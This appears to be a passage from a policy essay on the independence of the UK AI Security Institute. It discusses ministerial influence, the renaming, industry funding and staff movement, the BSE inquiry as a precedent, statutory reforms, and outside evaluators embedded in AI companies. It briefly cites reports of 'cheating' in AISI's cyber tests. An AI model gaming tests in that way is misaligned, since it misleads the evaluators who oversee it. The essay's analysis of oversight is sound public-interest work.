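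Ministers tend to describe alignment research as a way to increase trust. When the government announced new funding for the Alignment Project in February 2026, Narayan called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said that alignment research "tackles this head-on" (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Successful research might instead reduce trust. If one of the 60 funded projects shows that a widely used safety technique fails, people ought to trust the models that use it less.

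The ministers' argument is not cynical, though, because people will probably use AI more in the long run if it is safer. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which also wants AI throughout the economy, says this "will not happen if AI is not trusted" and concludes that Britain needs tougher law. Safety and adoption conflict mainly in the short run. Suppose AISI finds a serious fault in a model a month before ministers plan to put it into job centres. The officials responsible for adoption would want time to fix the problem quietly, and they would work in the same department as the people who found it.

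Ministers also have some control over when the public hears from AISI. The November letter to Burnham was AISI's most prominent statement on alignment, and according to 10 Downing Street, it came out because the Prime Minister asked AISI to publish it. The government's web page for the letter lists No 10 and Burnham as its source, not AISI. Burnham deserves credit for publishing so quickly, but if he had kept the letter private, few people outside government would have known it existed.

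Parliament has had some trouble reaching AISI directly. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that a July request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that AISI had then offered a date when MPs would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", he wrote. AISI did give evidence on 13 October, on a panel with senior government officials. The delay may have been disorganisation, but MPs cannot easily check a minister's account of the evidence if they have to wait three months to question the scientists.

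Dependence on ministers could lead AISI to overstate AI risks as well as play them down. On 24 October, after an alarming few months, the government announced a further £120 million for AISI (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). A body whose funding grows when AI looks dangerous has some incentive to exaggerate the danger.

### What the new names meant

People have interpreted the 2025 renamings differently. The British government said that "security" described the serious risks AISI would concentrate on, and that its work would not change. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) welcomed the new name as a turn away from existential risk, which it called "speculative and distracting", and towards more mundane dangers such as weapons and cyber-attacks. A less favourable interpretation is that ministers were narrowing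 what a public body could investigate. The change removed bias from AISI's remit, and it came three days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris.

AISI's later actions fit none of these very well. It published its first alignment tests of named models nine months after the renaming, and by November 2026 its directors were warning the Prime Minister about AI that people could not oversee. So the change to "security" did not end the work on loss of control, whether people had hoped or feared it would. But the critics were right about bias, which AISI did drop.

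The American change went further. When Howard Lutnick announced it, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and the new centre took on the job of opposing foreign rules that burden American companies. More charitably, Lutnick may have saved the centre by giving it a purpose the administration liked. It kept signing testing agreements with developers, but by August 2026 it had stopped publishing its reports.

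In both countries a minister changed the body's name and emphasis by announcement, without a vote in the legislature. This power seems a bigger threat to independence than the choice of name. A future minister could drop alignment from AISI's remit as easily as Kyle dropped bias.

### Company money and company people

OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the £27 million total. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also support the fund, and its advisory board includes a scientist from Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The advisory board also includes Yoshua Bengio, a critic of the industry.

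This money gives the companies fairly little influence. It pays for grants to outside researchers, not for AISI's testers, and AISI's budget is more than ten times OpenAI's contribution. The companies could still affect which questions researchers study. A project on making models follow instructions might appeal more to a corporate donor than one on whether companies should build such models at all. Under the government's October package, OpenAI and Anthropic are to give a new national biosecurity laboratory a larger sum, £200 million in credits for using their models. The terms had not been disclosed when TVN24's *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony* reported the plan. None of the credits go to AISI, but the laboratory will depend on products that AISI tests.

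People move between the companies and government in both directions. Leung worked at OpenAI before joining AISI, and Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such an institute would be difficult to staff any other way, because until recently almost nobody outside the companies had trained a frontier model. A background in industry doesn't necessarily make people lenient. Irving, for example, now wants to pause AI development.

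Moves from government to AI companies are more worrying, since an official who hopes for a job at a company may hesitate to offend it. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI, has become a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* noted that as Prime Minister he had introduced policies that "could be seen as beneficial" to such a company. In 2026 Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a job at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public research funder that also supports the Alignment Project. Chi Onwurah described the job as a "global lobbying role", and in her House of Commons letter of 4 September she called holding both posts "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford resigned from ARIA, and Byrne asked whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior policy roles and technology companies.

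No published evidence seems to show that any of these links changed an AISI finding. Sceptical readers can still cite the links as a reason for doubt, and AISI could answer them more easily if it published its staff's financial interests and its rules on staff taking jobs with companies whose models they have tested.

### The precedent of BSE

Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food is a well-documented example of a department that promoted an industry while reassuring the public about its products. In the 1980s it was responsible for both the farming industry and food safety. In 1986 government vets identified BSE, or "mad cow disease", in British cattle. An expert working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood reported in 1989 that the risk to people was remote, but warned that the implications would be extremely serious if this was wrong. For years officials repeated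 the reassurance and often left out the warning. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably passed to people. The human form of the disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

The official inquiry, led by Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000. It found that ministers and officials had sincerely believed the risk was remote, and it did not find that the government had lied. They had concentrated on reassuring people because they feared an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry called this campaign of reassurance a mistake. When the government admitted the danger in 1996, the public felt betrayed and became less willing to believe what it told them about other risks.

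Officials' sincerity therefore does little to protect the public from being misled. The officials who overstated AISI's findings in the press release on the Trends Report may well have believed what they wrote, but they left out AISI's reservations, much as their predecessors had left out Southwood's.

The comparison has limits. Southwood's experts thought the danger was unlikely, whereas AISI's directors say they are highly uncertain. Burnham also repeated their warning prominently, so fear of overreaction does not always stop ministers from publicising a risk. And governments can also lose trust by sounding too alarmed. In July 2009 England's chief medical officer published a worst case of 65,000 deaths from swine flu, and fewer than 500 people died. The figure was a planning assumption, not a prediction, but many people remembered it as a false alarm. In both cases, the safest course would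 have been to publish what the scientists thought, including how they might be wrong.

By the time Phillips reported, the government had moved food safety out of the agriculture ministry into a new Food Standards Agency. The agency operates at arm's length from ministers, and the law lets it publish the advice it gives them.

### The case for believing AISI

A state body can do some things that no university or charity can. To judge whether a model would help someone build a chemical weapon, a tester needs to know which steps are difficult, and much of that knowledge is secret. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave this as a reason for creating the institute, and it still holds. An institute inside government can also combine its results with intelligence on what hostile groups are trying to do and tell a minister the same day. Outsiders have to take the secret part of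 its work on trust.

AISI has also published much that must have been unwelcome to the ministers and companies it depends on, including reports of cheating in its cyber tests and of its own security failure in July. Perhaps the best evidence is the critical study of Anthropic's Mythos 5 by Järviniemi and colleagues. AISI published it on 23 October, less than two months after Anthropic had withheld a model from it and while AISI's future access was still uncertain. Anthropic then let AISI test its next model before release.

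These findings show that AISI can publish bad news about companies and about itself. They do not show how often it has decided against publishing, because outsiders see only what it publishes. There is less evidence about whether it can publish bad news for ministers, because its public reports rarely assess government policy.

### Making AISI more independent

Before AISI was renamed, the government told MPs that it would put the institute on a statutory footing and introduce binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models (Society for Computers and Law, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). Press reports at the time suggested that a bill would make AISI an arm's-length body (Tony Blair Institute, *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*). But in July 2025, when asked about statutory powers for AISI, Clark told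 Parliament that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). In November 2026, MPs still listed the lack of legal powers to access models among ten critical weaknesses in Britain's safeguards (Society for Computers and Law).

A statute could fix AISI's remit, so that a minister would need a vote in Parliament to remove alignment from it. Brookings similarly wanted Congress to authorise the American institute permanently, with nonpartisan technical staff. A statute could also compel companies to hand over models, but this would have done little for Britain in September, because no British law can cancel an American export order. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic would have had no British sales of Mythos 5.1 to lose, because the model was available only to American organisations.

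The MPs propose keeping AISI as a scientific adviser and giving enforcement powers to a separate regulator. This might help AISI keep the companies' trust, although the companies would know that anything they showed its scientists could reach the regulator.

Parliament could require AISI to announce, within a few weeks of finishing a test, which model it had tested, the main results, and what kinds of detail it had withheld and why. The law would need exceptions for dangerous information. But companies might refuse access if they knew that bad results would always become public, so unless AISI also had the power to demand access to models, this duty could leave it with less to report.

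Official statistics offer another model. Under a law passed in 2007, the UK Statistics Authority answers to Parliament, not to ministers. Statisticians announce release dates in advance, which makes it hard to delay unwelcome figures, and the Authority can publicly correct a minister who misuses them. With the same independence and powers, AISI could have published a correction to the government's press release on the Trends Report. It would still need to brief ministers at once about an urgent danger, but it could then publish on a fixed date. This reform seems the best suited to what went wrong with BSE, because it protects the scientists' wording. It would also be cheap, and companies would have little reason to object.

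### Evaluators inside the companies

Some companies have meanwhile given outside evaluators access. On 9 September, as the row over Mythos 5.1 broke, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an outside institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* set out the terms on 15 October, under which six staff of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, would have access much like that of employees. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described its arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, and two organisations that study the inner workings of models, Transluce and Goodfire.

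| Evaluator | What it can see | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models that companies agree to share | No legal duty to publish; leaves out dangerous details and companies' names at its discretion |
| METR at Anthropic | Access similar to an employee's, for six people | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR | More limited rights to publish |
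| METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Whatever falls within each body's agreed scope | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

METR's new terms are a clear improvement. When METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic still had the right to block publication, though it did not do so. The OpenAI terms are harder to judge, because "confidential information" could cover a great deal at a company that keeps most of its research secret, and a finding could stop being useful during a two-month delay.

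Even narrow redactions can matter. If a company removes much of the evidence, readers can see the conclusion but can't tell whether it follows. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had done this. Evaluators can partly make up for such redactions by stating, as METR has done, how much the company removed and whether the missing material would change a reader's mind.

The main advantage of working inside a company is that evaluators can learn about models it has not released. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. The estimate concerned an internal model more advanced than the one Anthropic was about to release. AISI could not have told the public this from its pre-release tests, however independent it was, because those tests begin when a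 company decides to share a model.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but the law puts those examiners there, and a bank that dislikes their findings cannot remove them. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and could presumably stop doing so. Burnham's suggestion that independent experts might work inside AI companies would be much stronger if a law required the companies to admit them. For the leading models, that would probably have to be an American law, and in September the White House was reluctant to let British testers see even a finished model before US government testers had.
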